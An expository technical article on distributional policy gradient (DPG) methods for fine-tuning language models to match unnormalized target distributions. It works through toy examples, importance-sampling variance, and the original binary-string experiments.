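# Distributional policy gradient algorithms for fitting language models to unnormalized target distributions

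## The problem of matching a distribution that can be scored but not sampled

Distributional policy gradients (DPG) are a family of algorithms for fine-tuning language models. The user supplies a function that scores finished texts, and training adjusts the model so that it produces each text with a probability proportional to its score. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead pushes the model toward whatever scores highest. Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019) introduced the method in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* and tried it on binary strings 30 symbols long. Kruszewski, Rozen and Dymetman (2023) list later uses in *disco*, including code generators whose output has to compile and summarizers that should not name people or places absent from the source.

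### How a language model gives a text its probability

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they build a text from left to right. The text is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a fixed vocabulary of roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand entries. Given the tokens so far, the network outputs one real number per vocabulary entry, a logit. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides by their sum, which gives a probability for each possible next token. The probability of a whole sequence x is the product of these next-token probabilities:

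π_θ(x) = π_θ(x₁) · π_θ(x₂ | x₁) · π_θ(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

Here θ stands for the network's parameters, and the final factor is the probability of a token that marks the end of the text. Without that token, the probabilities of all texts of any given length would sum to one, so the total over all lengths would be infinite. Aboulalaâ (2026) explains in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that including the token makes the probabilities of all finite texts sum to one, provided that generation is certain to stop eventually.

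Sampling is easy for the same reason. We draw a token from the softmax, append it to the sequence, and run the network again, repeating until the end marker is drawn. One run of this procedure gives an exact sample x from π_θ, and the product of the drawn tokens' probabilities is π_θ(x). In reinforcement learning, such a model is called a policy. Here, "policy" means the model being trained, and the base model a(x) is the pretrained language model from which training starts.

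### A score on whole texts

DPG needs an unnormalized target P(x), which assigns a non-negative score to every sequence x. Researchers also call P an energy-based model because physicists often write such scores as exp(−energy). Summing P over all sequences gives the partition function Z, and dividing P by Z gives the probability distribution p(x) = P(x)/Z.

A toy example has only four possible sequences. The filter b(x) is 1 if a sequence meets some requirement and 0 otherwise, and the target is P(x) = a(x)b(x).

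| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model a | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Filter b | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Unnormalized target P | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Normalized target p | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

Z is 0.10, which is also the base model's acceptance rate, the share of its samples that pass the filter.

Writing down p was trivial here, but generating from it token by token is hard, because P scores finished sequences and a generator has to choose the first token before anything is finished. Suppose that A and C begin with the token u, and B and D with the token v. The probability that a text from p begins with u is the sum of P over everything that begins with u, divided by Z, which is (0 + 0.09)/0.10 = 0.9. With four sequences, the sum takes one addition, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 and twenty tokens still to come, it has about 10⁹⁴ terms. Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based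 Perspective on Machine Learning*, derive the general formula and note that this sum over continuations is as intractable as Z itself. An autoregressive network can sample in one pass because it never computes the sum and instead uses logits that are learned substitutes for its logarithm.

Sampling from the base model while forbidding any token from which no passing text can follow ensures that every output passes the filter, but it can produce those outputs in the wrong proportions. In the toy case, the base model opens with u 79 percent of the time and with v 21 percent. The rule allows both openings because each can lead to passing text, then forces C after u and D after v. It therefore produces C with probability 0.79 and D with probability 0.21, which is twice as often as D should appear.

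Pachet and Roy (2026) show in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* that no efficient general repair is likely to exist. They construct a model that first writes m random bits, read as a true-or-false assignment to the m variables of a logical formula, and stops right after them only if the assignment satisfies the formula. Every next-token probability in this model is quick to compute. But the probability that a text is exactly m + 1 tokens long equals the number of satisfying assignments divided by 2^m. Computing the normalizer for "exactly this length" would therefore give the number of solutions of an arbitrary formula, and no efficient algorithm is known for that problem. This is a worst-case result, and some conditions are easy to handle. For instance, the model can meet a required opening by continuing from it.

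"Cannot be sampled" also needs qualification, because one can always sample a filter target by drawing from the base model and discarding the texts that fail. This takes about ten draws per accepted text in the toy case, and about 10,000 when only one text in 10,000 meets the requirement. For other targets, rejection sampling requires an upper bound on the ratio between P(x) and the probability of drawing x, and Parshakova and colleagues point out that a reasonable bound is not always available. *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation* (Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman, 2020) observes that the ratio p(x)/p(x′) can be computed without Z, which cancels, while p(x) itself needs Z, and that even a known Z produces no samples. In the *disco* software library, a language model has both a sampling and a scoring function, while a constrained target has only a scoring function.

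DPG trains a new autoregressive model to approximate p. This requires extra computation once, during training, and sampling from the new model then takes the usual amount of computation for an autoregressive model.

### Three forms of target

The method accepts any P, but the targets in this literature mostly take the base model and multiply it by something.

The filter target P(x) = a(x)b(x) preserves the relative probabilities of passing sequences. C is nine times as likely as D under both the base model and p. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, proves that of all distributions producing only passing sequences, p is the closest to the base model in the Kullback–Leibler divergence defined below.

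To make features appear at desired frequencies, the target takes the form P(x) = a(x)exp(λ·φ(x)), where φ(x) is a list of features measured on the text and λ is a list of fitted weights, one per feature. Khalifa and colleagues give the example of a model whose texts should all be about sports and half of which should mention a female character. No single text can satisfy or violate "half", so a reward computed one text at a time cannot express it. In the toy case, suppose we want half the outputs to pass the filter instead of all of them. A weight of λ = log 9 multiplies the scores of C and D by nine, so P = (0.70, 0.20, 0.81, 0.09), Z = 1.8 and p is about (0.39, 0.11, 0.45, 0.05). The ratio of A to B is still 7 to 2 and that of C to D is still 9 to 1, because sequences with equal features always keep their proportions. As before, p is the closest distribution to the base model among those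 with the requested frequencies. The filter target is the special case in which every feature is a yes-or-no test and every requested frequency is 100 percent.

If the preference is a learned reward r(x), such as a network's prediction of human ratings, the form is P(x) = a(x)exp(r(x)/β). Texts with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, one extra point of reward multiplies a text's relative probability by exp(1/β), and every text the base model could produce remains possible. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for drifting from the base model has the same optimum, p. Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) object in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* that β has no clear meaning. This is a fair objection, since it is hard to tell in advance what β = 0.1 will do to a model. With a yes-or-no reward, however, the formula coincides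 with the frequency form at λ = 1/β, so one can choose a pass rate and solve for β, as Dymetman does. As β shrinks toward zero, p approaches the filter target.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

To fit a policy to p one needs a measure of how far apart they are. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the usual choice, and it depends on the order of its arguments:

Forward KL: D_KL(p, π_θ) = Σ p(x) log( p(x) / π_θ(x) )

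Reverse KL: D_KL(π_θ, p) = Σ π_θ(x) log( π_θ(x) / p(x) )

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the policy matches the target p and positive otherwise, but they penalize different mistakes. Forward KL heavily penalizes a policy for leaving out outputs that are possible under p, while reverse KL heavily penalizes it for producing outputs that are impossible under p. For example, if p gives C probability 0.9, D probability 0.1, and A and B zero, a policy that always produces C has a reverse KL of only log(1/0.9), about 0.105, but an infinite forward KL because it never produces D. A policy that samples from p nine times in ten and otherwise produces A or B has a forward KL of about 0.105, but an infinite reverse KL because p gives A and B zero probability.

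A softmax never outputs an exact zero, so an ordinary neural policy always assigns some probability to sequences that fail the filter. Dymetman points out that the reverse KL to a filter target is therefore infinite for every such policy and cannot be used to compare them. The forward KL, which DPG minimizes, remains usable. Fitting a language model to a corpus by maximum likelihood also minimizes the forward KL, with the corpus in place of p.

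*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the drawback of covering the whole target distribution to the first-attempt accuracy of reasoning models. A loss that requires coverage can leave substantial probability on wrong answers that lie between the right ones, whereas a policy trained with a loss of the reverse kind may drop some right answers entirely.

The forward KL is an average over samples from p, which are unavailable. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) gives this as the reason FlowRL, an earlier method for training reasoning models to match a distribution, used the reverse KL. DPG uses importance sampling to avoid needing samples from p.

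### Importance sampling

Suppose we want the average of some quantity f(x) under p but can only draw from another distribution q, the proposal. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) changes nothing:

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) · [ p(x)/q(x) ] · f(x)

The right-hand side is an average under q, so one can estimate it by drawing samples from q, multiplying each f(x) by the importance weight p(x)/q(x), and taking the mean. This estimate is unbiased as long as q can produce everything that p can.

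With the base model as the proposal, the weights in the toy case are 0 for A and B and 10 for C and D. A thousand draws contain on average 700 A's, 200 B's, 90 C's and 10 D's. Counting each of the ten D's with weight 10 and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.1, the correct probability of D under p. This estimate requires no samples from p, but 900 of the 1,000 draws contribute nothing because their weight is 0.

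The weights p(x)/q(x) contain Z, which is unknown in real problems. The unnormalized weights P(x)/q(x) do not, and their average over draws from q estimates Z. In this example the unnormalized weights are 0 or 1, so 100 ones in a thousand draws give an estimate of 0.10. Z also cancels if we divide the weighted sum by the sum of the weights (10/100 is again 0.1). This self-normalized estimate has a small bias that vanishes as the number of draws grows. Khalifa and colleagues use it to fit the weights λ.

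### REINFORCE, and why a high score is the wrong goal

The other ingredient is REINFORCE, the simplest policy gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. Each text has a reward R(x), and the aim is to change θ so that the average reward of the policy's samples goes up. Since the gradient of log π_θ(x) is the gradient of π_θ(x) divided by π_θ(x), we have ∇π_θ(x) = π_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x), and therefore

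∇ Σ π_θ(x) R(x) = Σ π_θ(x) R(x) ∇log π_θ(x)

The right-hand side is again an average over the policy's own samples. In practice, one samples a text, computes its reward, finds the direction in parameter space that would make the text more likely, and takes a step in that direction with size proportional to the reward. The reward doesn't have to be differentiable, so it can come from a compiler or a pass-or-fail test.

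Using P(x) as the reward does not fit the policy to p. In the toy case, the average of P is 0.09 times the probability of C plus 0.01 times the probability of D. The policy that maximizes this average puts all its probability on C and scores 0.09, while the target p averages only 0.082. Parshakova and colleagues note that, for sequence models in general, maximizing the expected score tends to concentrate the probability on a few sequences. If the policy has one adjustable logit per sequence and starts at the base model, the initial gradient on C's logit is about 400 times the gradient on D's. Early in training, once C's probability reaches roughly 11 percent, the average score exceeds D's score of 0.01 and the gradient on D's logit turns negative, although D passes the filter just as C does.

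Rewarding b(x) instead removes the preference for C, but any mix of C and D, including all of one, earns the full average reward of 1. The reward therefore doesn't steer REINFORCE toward p over any other mix. Korbak and colleagues describe how a real model rewarded for avoiding toxic language may degenerate into repeating one nonsensical, nontoxic sentence.

DPG keeps the form of the REINFORCE update but replaces the fixed reward with an importance weight, so the optimal policy is p rather than one that produces only C.

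## The importance-weighted gradient and the original algorithm

DPG lowers the forward KL divergence by gradient descent, with weighted samples from a proposal q in place of samples from the target p.

### From the forward KL to a weighted update

Writing log(p/π_θ) as a difference splits the forward KL into two sums:

D_KL(p, π_θ) = Σ p(x) log p(x) − Σ p(x) log π_θ(x)

The first sum does not contain θ, so training cannot change it. The second, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy CE(p, π_θ), the average of −log π_θ(x) over texts from p. Minimizing the cross-entropy therefore also minimizes the KL divergence. The lowest possible cross-entropy is the entropy of p, about 0.325 in the toy case, rather than zero as for the KL divergence.

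Since p(x) does not depend on θ either, the gradient acts only on log π_θ(x):

∇CE(p, π_θ) = −Σ p(x) ∇log π_θ(x)

With samples from p, we could follow this gradient by ordinary supervised training, making each sampled text a little more likely. Without them, we multiply and divide by q(x) and write p(x) as P(x)/Z:

∇CE(p, π_θ) = −Σ q(x) · [ p(x)/q(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

= −(1/Z) Σ q(x) · [ P(x)/q(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

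The last sum is an average over texts drawn from q, and a program can compute every quantity inside it. Descent moves against the gradient, so the update for one sampled text x is

θ ← θ + α · [ P(x)/q(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

where α is the learning rate. The factor 1/Z has disappeared because it is the same positive number for every text and at every point in training. As Parshakova and colleagues note, it only rescales the learning rate. In the toy case, where Z is 0.1, an update with P/q is one tenth as long as the same update with p/q. If only one base-model text in 10,000 meets a requirement, the factor is 10,000, so a learning rate tuned on one target can be far too small for another. The shortcut also stops working when each prompt has its own target, because each prompt then has its own Z.

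As in any importance sampling, the proposal must be able to generate every text that p can. If the proposal never generates D, the average contains only the term for C, so the policy learns to generate C every time, and the samples give no sign that D is missing. A proposal that also generates failing texts only wastes samples.

A neural language model with a softmax output meets this condition automatically, as Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) point out in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. But some common sampling shortcuts break it. Top-k sampling, for example, draws only from the k most likely tokens at each step, so any text that needs a less likely token has probability zero. The condition also guarantees only that the estimate is right on average. A text that q generates once in a billion draws satisfies the condition but will almost never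 appear in a batch.

If q equaled p, every text would have the same weight. Khalifa and colleagues observe that the algorithm would then be standard supervised training, except that the samples would come from p rather than from a fixed training set.

### Sampling from the current policy

The most obvious proposal is the policy itself. Setting q = π_θ gives the on-policy version of DPG:

θ ← θ + α · [ P(x)/π_θ(x) ] · ∇log π_θ(x)

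Dividing by π_θ(x) makes the update depend on how often the policy already generates a text. Suppose the policy in the toy case has reached (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005). Its samples pass the filter 60 percent of the time, but it generates D much too rarely.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy π | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.595 | 0.005 |
| Normalized target p | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Weight P/π | 0 | 0 | 0.151 | 2 |
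| Average push on the logit | −0.030 | −0.010 | +0.0305 | +0.0095 |

Each sampled D gets about 13 times the weight of a sampled C, but the policy samples C 119 times as often, so the total weight still favors C. A thousand draws contain, on average, 595 C's with a combined weight of 90 and five D's with a combined weight of 10, which matches the target's ratio of nine to one.

The last row of the table assumes that the policy has one adjustable logit per sequence. Sampling a sequence with positive weight raises its logit and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. The expected gradient for each logit is Z · (p(x) − π(x)), which is positive for sequences the policy generates too rarely, negative for those it generates too often, and zero when the two probabilities are equal. A and B have zero weight, but they still lose probability because every update that raises C or D takes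 probability away from the other sequences.

At the same point, REINFORCE with the filter b(x) as its reward would give an average push of 0.238 on C's logit and 0.002 on D's, a ratio of 119, compared with about three for DPG. Once the policy reached (0, 0, 0.99, 0.01), REINFORCE's average push would be zero, whereas DPG would still lower C's logit and raise D's until C was nine times as likely as D.

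*Distillation* means training a student model to imitate a teacher. *$D^2$-OPD* (2026), a recent distillation method, uses the same difference between target and policy, but for single tokens. It uses the forward KL because the push on a token approaches the token's target probability as the student's probability for it goes to zero, whereas the push from the reverse KL vanishes. It computes this gradient by summing exactly over the teacher's most likely tokens, because the weights on rarely sampled tokens can be large, which would make an estimate from the student's samples noisy. DPG has to rely on samples because it works with whole texts, for which no such sum is feasible. Under the policy in the table, about 61 percent of 100-text batches contain no D.

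### Why DPG does not maximize its pseudo-reward

Because the on-policy update looks like REINFORCE, it is tempting to read P(x)/π_θ(x) as a reward that training drives upward. The average of this quantity under the policy is

Σ π_θ(x) · P(x)/π_θ(x) = Σ P(x) = Z

and Z is a constant. For the policy in the table, the average is 0.595 × 0.151 + 0.005 × 2 = 0.1. For the base model it is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 1, also 0.1. Any policy that can write both C and D gets the same value, so there is nothing to maximize. It also follows that a plot of the average pseudo-reward during on-policy training gives no sign of progress. What it shows is a noisy estimate of Z.

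The resemblance to REINFORCE breaks down because the reward in REINFORCE is a fixed property of the text, while P(x)/π_θ(x) changes whenever θ does. Korbak and colleagues separate the two cases with the product rule. For a pseudo-reward R_θ(x) that depends on the policy,

∇ Σ π_θ(x) R_θ(x) = Σ π_θ(x) ∇R_θ(x) + Σ π_θ(x) R_θ(x) ∇log π_θ(x)

DPG follows only the second term. With an ordinary reward, the first term is zero, so the second is the whole gradient. Here the gradient of P(x)/π_θ(x) is −[P(x)/π_θ(x)] ∇log π_θ(x), so the two terms cancel, as they must if the average is constant.

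A pseudo-reward that depends on the policy does not always cause this problem. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the pseudo-reward r(x) − β log(π_θ(x)/a(x)), which also changes with θ. However, the gradient term that comes from differentiating this pseudo-reward is −β times the average of ∇log π_θ(x) under the policy, and that average is always zero because the probabilities of all texts sum to one. KL-penalized training therefore does maximize its average pseudo-reward, unlike DPG.

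In code, automatic differentiation must treat the weight P(x)/π_θ(x) as a constant. If it also differentiates through the weight, each text's gradient contribution is multiplied by an unwanted factor of 1 − log π_θ(x). A probability of e⁻⁵⁰ is not unusual for a text of a few dozen tokens, and such a text would contribute 51 times the correct amount.

Korbak and colleagues still find the comparison with reinforcement learning useful. At any fixed θ, estimating the DPG gradient from a batch is the same statistical problem as estimating a REINFORCE gradient, so techniques for reducing noise carry over, including the baseline they borrow.

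### The off-policy algorithm

Parshakova and colleagues report that on-policy training had difficulty converging in their initial experiments. They think this was probably partly because the distribution that supplied the samples kept changing. They note that ordinary policy gradients have a similar problem, which the reinforcement learning algorithms TRPO and PPO address by limiting how quickly the policy can change. Their explanation is a reasonable guess, since they give no measurements from those first runs.

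Large weights may also have contributed. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter theorem prover on samples from its current policy. They used a family of losses ranging from the forward KL to the reverse KL, and found training unstable toward the forward end unless they capped the pseudo-reward. A text that the policy rarely samples can have a very large P/π_θ even if the policy is changing slowly.

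The version that Parshakova and colleagues kept is off-policy. It samples from a separate copy of the model, which stays frozen for long stretches:

1. Copy the initial model into both the policy π_θ and the proposal q.
2. Draw a text x from q, compute P(x) and q(x), and change θ by α · [P(x)/q(x)] · ∇log π_θ(x).
3. After a series of such updates, compare the policy with q on a validation set of held-out texts. If the policy has the lower perplexity, copy it into q.
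4. Go back to step 2, and return π_θ when training ends.

Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log probability per token, so a lower value means that the model assigns higher probability to the held-out texts. The rule replaces the source of the samples only when the new source is measurably better. Parshakova and colleagues say this algorithm worked much better than the on-policy version, and they used it in all the experiments they report.

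While q is frozen, the weight P(x)/q(x) does not depend on θ, so training is gradient descent on a fixed objective, a weighted log-likelihood. In the toy case, with q frozen at (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005), a sampled C always has weight 0.151 and a sampled D always has weight 2, even after the policy has learned to generate D often enough. When the policy equals p, the updates average to zero, although each update still pushes the policy toward the sampled text.

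Off-policy training adds stability but needs a second copy of the model in memory, which Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues wanted to avoid. The replacement rule also needs held-out texts from the distribution that the policy should learn. Parshakova and colleagues had such texts because they had fitted their target to a dataset, but someone who builds a target from a base model and a filter usually has none. Khalifa and colleagues later replaced the perplexity comparison with an estimate of the KL divergence from the target, which needs only P.

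Copying the fitted policy into q makes it the proposal for the next round. A good proposal can also be the goal of training. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) describes DPG as a way to learn a proposal directly, by minimizing a single KL divergence over the full sequence.

### With a fixed base model and a filter, DPG is supervised training

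Suppose now that the proposal is the base model, that it never changes, and that the target is the filter target P(x) = a(x)b(x). The weight becomes

P(x)/q(x) = a(x)b(x)/a(x) = b(x)

which is 1 if the text passes and 0 if it fails. A failing text leaves θ unchanged, and a passing text gets an ordinary maximum-likelihood step. In the toy case, about a hundred of every thousand draws pass, and the policy trains on those texts exactly as if they were a corpus.

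People were already doing this under the name rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which draws many answers from a model, keeps the ones that pass a check, and trains on them in the usual supervised way. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues derive its loss from the DPG gradient and list two practical differences. First, rejection-sampling fine-tuning draws only from the base model, which may fail the check most of the time, whereas DPG can draw from the improved policy. Second, rejection-sampling fine-tuning goes over a finite pool of texts and can overfit them, while DPG keeps drawing new ones.

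An experiment by Khalifa and colleagues suggests how much a finite pool can matter. They wanted GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with roughly 120 million parameters, to use the word "amazing" in every text. They sampled a million texts, which took about 48 hours, and 4,600 of them contained the word. They set 500 of these aside for validation and fine-tuned the model on the rest. When the validation loss was lowest, only 56 percent of the model's outputs contained "amazing". Further training raised this share but also raised the validation loss, which means the model had begun to memorize its 4,100 training texts. Khalifa and colleagues take this as a hint that some constraints are hard to impose strictly without moving far from the original model. The experiment does not distinguish that explanation from the simpler one that 4,100 texts were too few.

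The equivalence with supervised training is exact only under the stated conditions. If the target distribution requires half the outputs to pass, as in the earlier toy example, the weights under the base model are 1 for A and B and 9 for C and D. Failing texts then also contribute, and training is supervised learning in which each passing text counts nine times as much as each failing one.

Replacing the proposal also changes the weights, and leaving them out then makes the policy learn the wrong proportions. Suppose we sample from the policy (0.30, 0.10, 0.595, 0.005), keep the texts that pass, and train on them with equal weight. The accepted texts are 99.2 percent C and 0.8 percent D, so the next policy learns those proportions, and repeating the procedure never brings D back to 10 percent. Weights of 0.151 for C and 2 for D correct this, so DPG can use an improved policy's higher acceptance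 rate without reproducing its accumulated errors.

### The experiment on binary strings

Parshakova and colleagues tested the algorithm on random 30-bit strings, filtered so that each contained a fixed substring, the motif. A 14-bit motif can start at 17 positions and matches at each with probability 1/16,384, so about one random string in a thousand contains it. The process is simple enough to compute its entropy exactly, so they could check their results against the lowest cross-entropy any model could reach.

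The target came from an earlier paper by Parshakova, Andreoli and Dymetman (2019), *Global Autoregressive Models for Data-Efficient Sequence Learning*. They first trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent neural network, on the available strings and used it as the base model a(x). They then multiplied its probabilities by exp(λ·φ(x)) and fitted λ so that the features φ had the same average under the target as in the data. In the DPG experiments, φ had one feature that detected the motif and four distractors with little or no predictive value. Some runs added two features for length.

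In a worked example in the earlier paper, fitting the weights to the data identified the feature that mattered. The weight for a missing motif was −10.1, which divides a string's score by about 24,000, while the weights on the distractors were close to zero.

Parshakova and colleagues used DPG to train a policy on this target and compared it with distillation, in which they drew exact samples from p by rejection sampling and trained a new LSTM on them. In the earlier paper, the distilled set contained 20,000 strings. They chose this setting partly because yes-or-no features make it easy to find the upper bound that rejection sampling needs, which let them compare DPG with a method that trains on exact samples from the target.

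They varied the number of original training strings from 500 to 20,000 and measured cross-entropy on 5,000 test strings and the motif's frequency in 2,000 generated strings. The figures below are ratios averaged over three motifs, two feature sets and two random seeds.

| Training strings | DPG cross-entropy ÷ initial model's | DPG cross-entropy ÷ lowest possible | DPG motif frequency ÷ initial model's | Distillation motif frequency ÷ initial model's |
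|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.76 | 1.18 | 281.5 | 224.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.762 | 1.178 | 240.4 | 218.2 |
| 5,000 | 0.865 | 1.059 | 34.7 | 28.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.968 | 1.023 | 2.17 | 2.04 |
| 20,000 | 1.0 | 1.006 | 1.03 | 1.01 |

When the initial model was trained on 500 strings, the DPG policy's cross-entropy was 0.76 times the initial model's, and the motif appeared about 281 times as often. The second figure is less impressive than it sounds because the initial model hardly ever produced the motif. If it did so only as often as random strings, which contain motifs of this length once or twice in a thousand, about 30 to 60 percent of the policy's strings would have contained the motif. With 20,000 training strings, the initial model learned the motif without DPG, and the gain nearly disappeared.

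The improvement on small datasets is due in large part to the motif feature. The earlier paper describes a detector for the exact motif as an extreme form of prior knowledge. When Parshakova and colleagues withheld it in that paper and supplied only detectors for part of the motif or for an extended version, the distilled policy still beat the initial model on small datasets but could not reach the lowest possible cross-entropy. The table is therefore evidence that a policy can learn the information in its target, but not evidence about where that information comes from.

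Across the five dataset sizes, DPG's cross-entropy was 0.4 to 1.9 percent higher than distillation's, and its motif frequency was 2 to 25 percent higher. Parshakova and colleagues conclude that the two methods have comparable efficiency. This is a good result for DPG, because it used no exact samples from p.

At 500 strings, cross-entropy was still 18 percent above the minimum. This error could have come from a poor target or from a policy that failed to match the target, and two further tests point to the target. In the first, Parshakova and colleagues estimated Z accurately for the fitted P, which let them compute the cross-entropy of p itself on the test strings. The policy's cross-entropy was extremely close to that of p. In the second, they skipped the fitting and defined P directly as the probability of a random string multiplied by a filter for the motif. The policy trained on this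 exact target came very close to the true process.

These strings use an alphabet of two bits and an end marker, so the experiment provides little evidence about natural language. But it already had the main difficulty of later work, which is that a few rare samples carry most of the importance weight. On the smallest datasets, the initial model, which was also the first proposal, was close to random noise, and only about one sampled string in a thousand had the motif. With a fitted weight like −10.1, the other 999 together counted about 4 percent as much as that one.

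## How the variance of importance weights limits learning

DPG's gradient estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from any one batch can be far off, and unequal importance weights increase this error. The size of the increase depends mainly on how far the proposal is from the target.

### The chi-square divergence

Let w(x) = p(x)/q(x) be the normalized weight. Its average under q is 1, because Σ q(x) · p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1. The chi-square divergence is the average squared distance of the weight from 1:

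χ²(p, q) = Σ q(x) (w(x) − 1)²

Since the mean weight is 1, this is the variance of the weights. Expanding the square gives

χ²(p, q) = Σ q(x) w(x)² − 2 Σ q(x) w(x) + Σ q(x) = Σ q(x) w(x)² − 1

so the second moment of the weights, Σ q(x) w(x)², equals 1 + χ²(p, q). In the toy case with the base model as proposal, a tenth of the draws have weight 10 and the rest have weight 0. The second moment is therefore 0.1 × 100 = 10, and χ² is 9.

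The divergence is zero only when q equals p. Even then, the gradient estimate varies from batch to batch because the texts differ, but only as much as in supervised training on samples from p.

### Effective sample size

The effective sample size converts χ² into a number of texts. Suppose we want the average μ of some quantity f(x) under p, where f could be one component of ∇log π_θ(x). With N draws from q, the self-normalized estimate has the error

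Σ wᵢ (f(xᵢ) − μ) / Σ wᵢ

For a large batch the denominator is close to N, so the variance of the estimate is roughly

(1/N) Σ q(x) w(x)² (f(x) − μ)² = (1/N) Σ p(x) w(x) (f(x) − μ)²

The next step is an approximation. As *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) explains, the derivation treats (f(x) − μ)² as unrelated to the weights. The average of the product then becomes a product of averages, and because the average of w under p is 1 + χ², the variance is (1 + χ²) · Var_p(f)/N. An average over n exact samples from p would have variance Var_p(f)/n. The two are equal when

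n = N / (1 + χ²(p, q))

In practice χ² is unknown, so people estimate the effective sample size from the batch as (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ². Multiplying all the weights by a constant leaves this ratio unchanged, so it can be computed from the unnormalized weights P/q.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the effective sample size formula to a 1992 technical report by Kong and argues that it is a poor approximation. The formula does not depend on f, the function whose expectation is being estimated, although the same batch can be adequate for estimating one quantity and useless for another. In tests on a bell-shaped target, with a proposal of the same width but a shifted center, the formula overestimated the true effective sample size at every shift, and the gap widened as the shift grew. With a proposal wider than the target, the formula sometimes underestimated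 it.

The quantity 1 + χ² is better justified as a guarantee. Agapiou, Papaspiliopoulos and colleagues (2015) prove in *Importance Sampling* that for any f between −1 and 1, the mean squared error of the self-normalized estimate is at most 4(1 + χ²)/N. A large true value of N/(1 + χ²) therefore rules out a large mean squared error for every such f, even if it predicts the error for a particular f badly.

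### What this means for a filter

For the filter target P(x) = a(x)b(x) with the base model as proposal, the weight p/q is 1/Z for texts that pass and 0 for the rest. A fraction Z of the draws pass, so the weights have second moment Z · (1/Z)² = 1/Z and variance 1/Z − 1. The effective sample size is N/(1/Z) = NZ, which is the expected number of passing texts in the batch. Treating the weights as unrelated to f introduces no error here, because all texts from p have the same weight.

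For a batch of 2,048 texts:

| Acceptance rate Z | Variance of p/q | Effective sample size NZ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 204.8 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 2.048 |
| 0.00001 | 99,999 | 0.02048 |

Suppose half the texts in p have some property. An estimate of that share from 205 passing texts has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, but an estimate from two can only be 0, 50 or 100 percent. The gradient estimate is also unreliable with two passing texts, because the update pulls the policy toward those particular texts. At Z = 0.00001, only about one batch in 49 contains a passing text.

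Programs that use P/q instead of p/q have weights of 0 and 1, with variance Z(1 − Z). At Z = 0.00001, this variance is about 0.00001 instead of 99,999, but the average gradient is also multiplied by Z, so the noise relative to the signal is the same.

### How many samples a given KL divergence requires

Going by the effective sample size, the batch should be several times larger than 1 + χ². Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, derive a different threshold: about exp(D_KL(p, q)) samples are necessary and sufficient, under a condition on the logarithm of the weight.

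By definition, the average of log w(x) over texts from p is D_KL(p, q). The condition is that log w(x) is usually close to this average for a text from p. Suppose it typically varies by s, and t is several times s. Then a batch of exp(D_KL + t) texts gives accurate estimates, but in a batch of exp(D_KL − t) texts the average weight is likely to be well below 1. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove a similar result for self-normalized estimates.

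In the filter case with q = a, the condition holds exactly. Every text from p has weight 1/Z, so log w(x) and D_KL(p, a) both equal log(1/Z), and exp(D_KL) is 1/Z. This agrees with 1 + χ² and with intuition, since 1/Z draws contain one passing text on average.

One passing text is not enough for an accurate estimate, and the theorem gives only a loose bound on how many more are needed. With n draws, its error bound in the filter case is (nZ)^(−1/4), so reducing it to 10 percent takes 10,000/Z draws. A direct calculation shows that 100/Z draws are enough to estimate Z to within about 10 percent. Chatterjee and Diaconis say that they did not try to make the bounds tight. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026) later showed in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* that, as Z approaches zero, the relative error vanishes if and only if nZ grows without limit.

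Outside the filter case, the two thresholds differ. exp(D_KL) is never larger than 1 + χ², and it can be smaller by any factor. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) attributes the gap to the KL divergence averaging the logarithm of the weights, which reduces the effect of rare, very large weights. Which threshold is the better guide depends on how much of the target's probability falls on samples with those weights.

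### Long texts

Small mismatches at each token can add up to a large mismatch over a whole text. Suppose that at every position the proposal chooses between two tokens with equal probability, while the target chooses the first with probability 0.55. The weight of one token is 1.1 or 0.9, and its second moment is 0.5 × 1.21 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 1.01. If the positions are independent, the weight of a text is the product of its token weights. Agapiou and colleagues show that its second moment is then the product of the token weights' second moments, which in this example is 1.01 to the power of the text's length.

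| Length in tokens | 1 + χ² | exp(D_KL) | Effective size of a batch of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.01 | 1.005 | 2,028 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 1.65 | 757 |
| 500 | 145 | 12 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 20,959 | 150 | 0.1 |

At 1,000 tokens, the median text from the proposal has a weight of about 0.007. The average weight is still 1, so some rare texts must have much larger weights.

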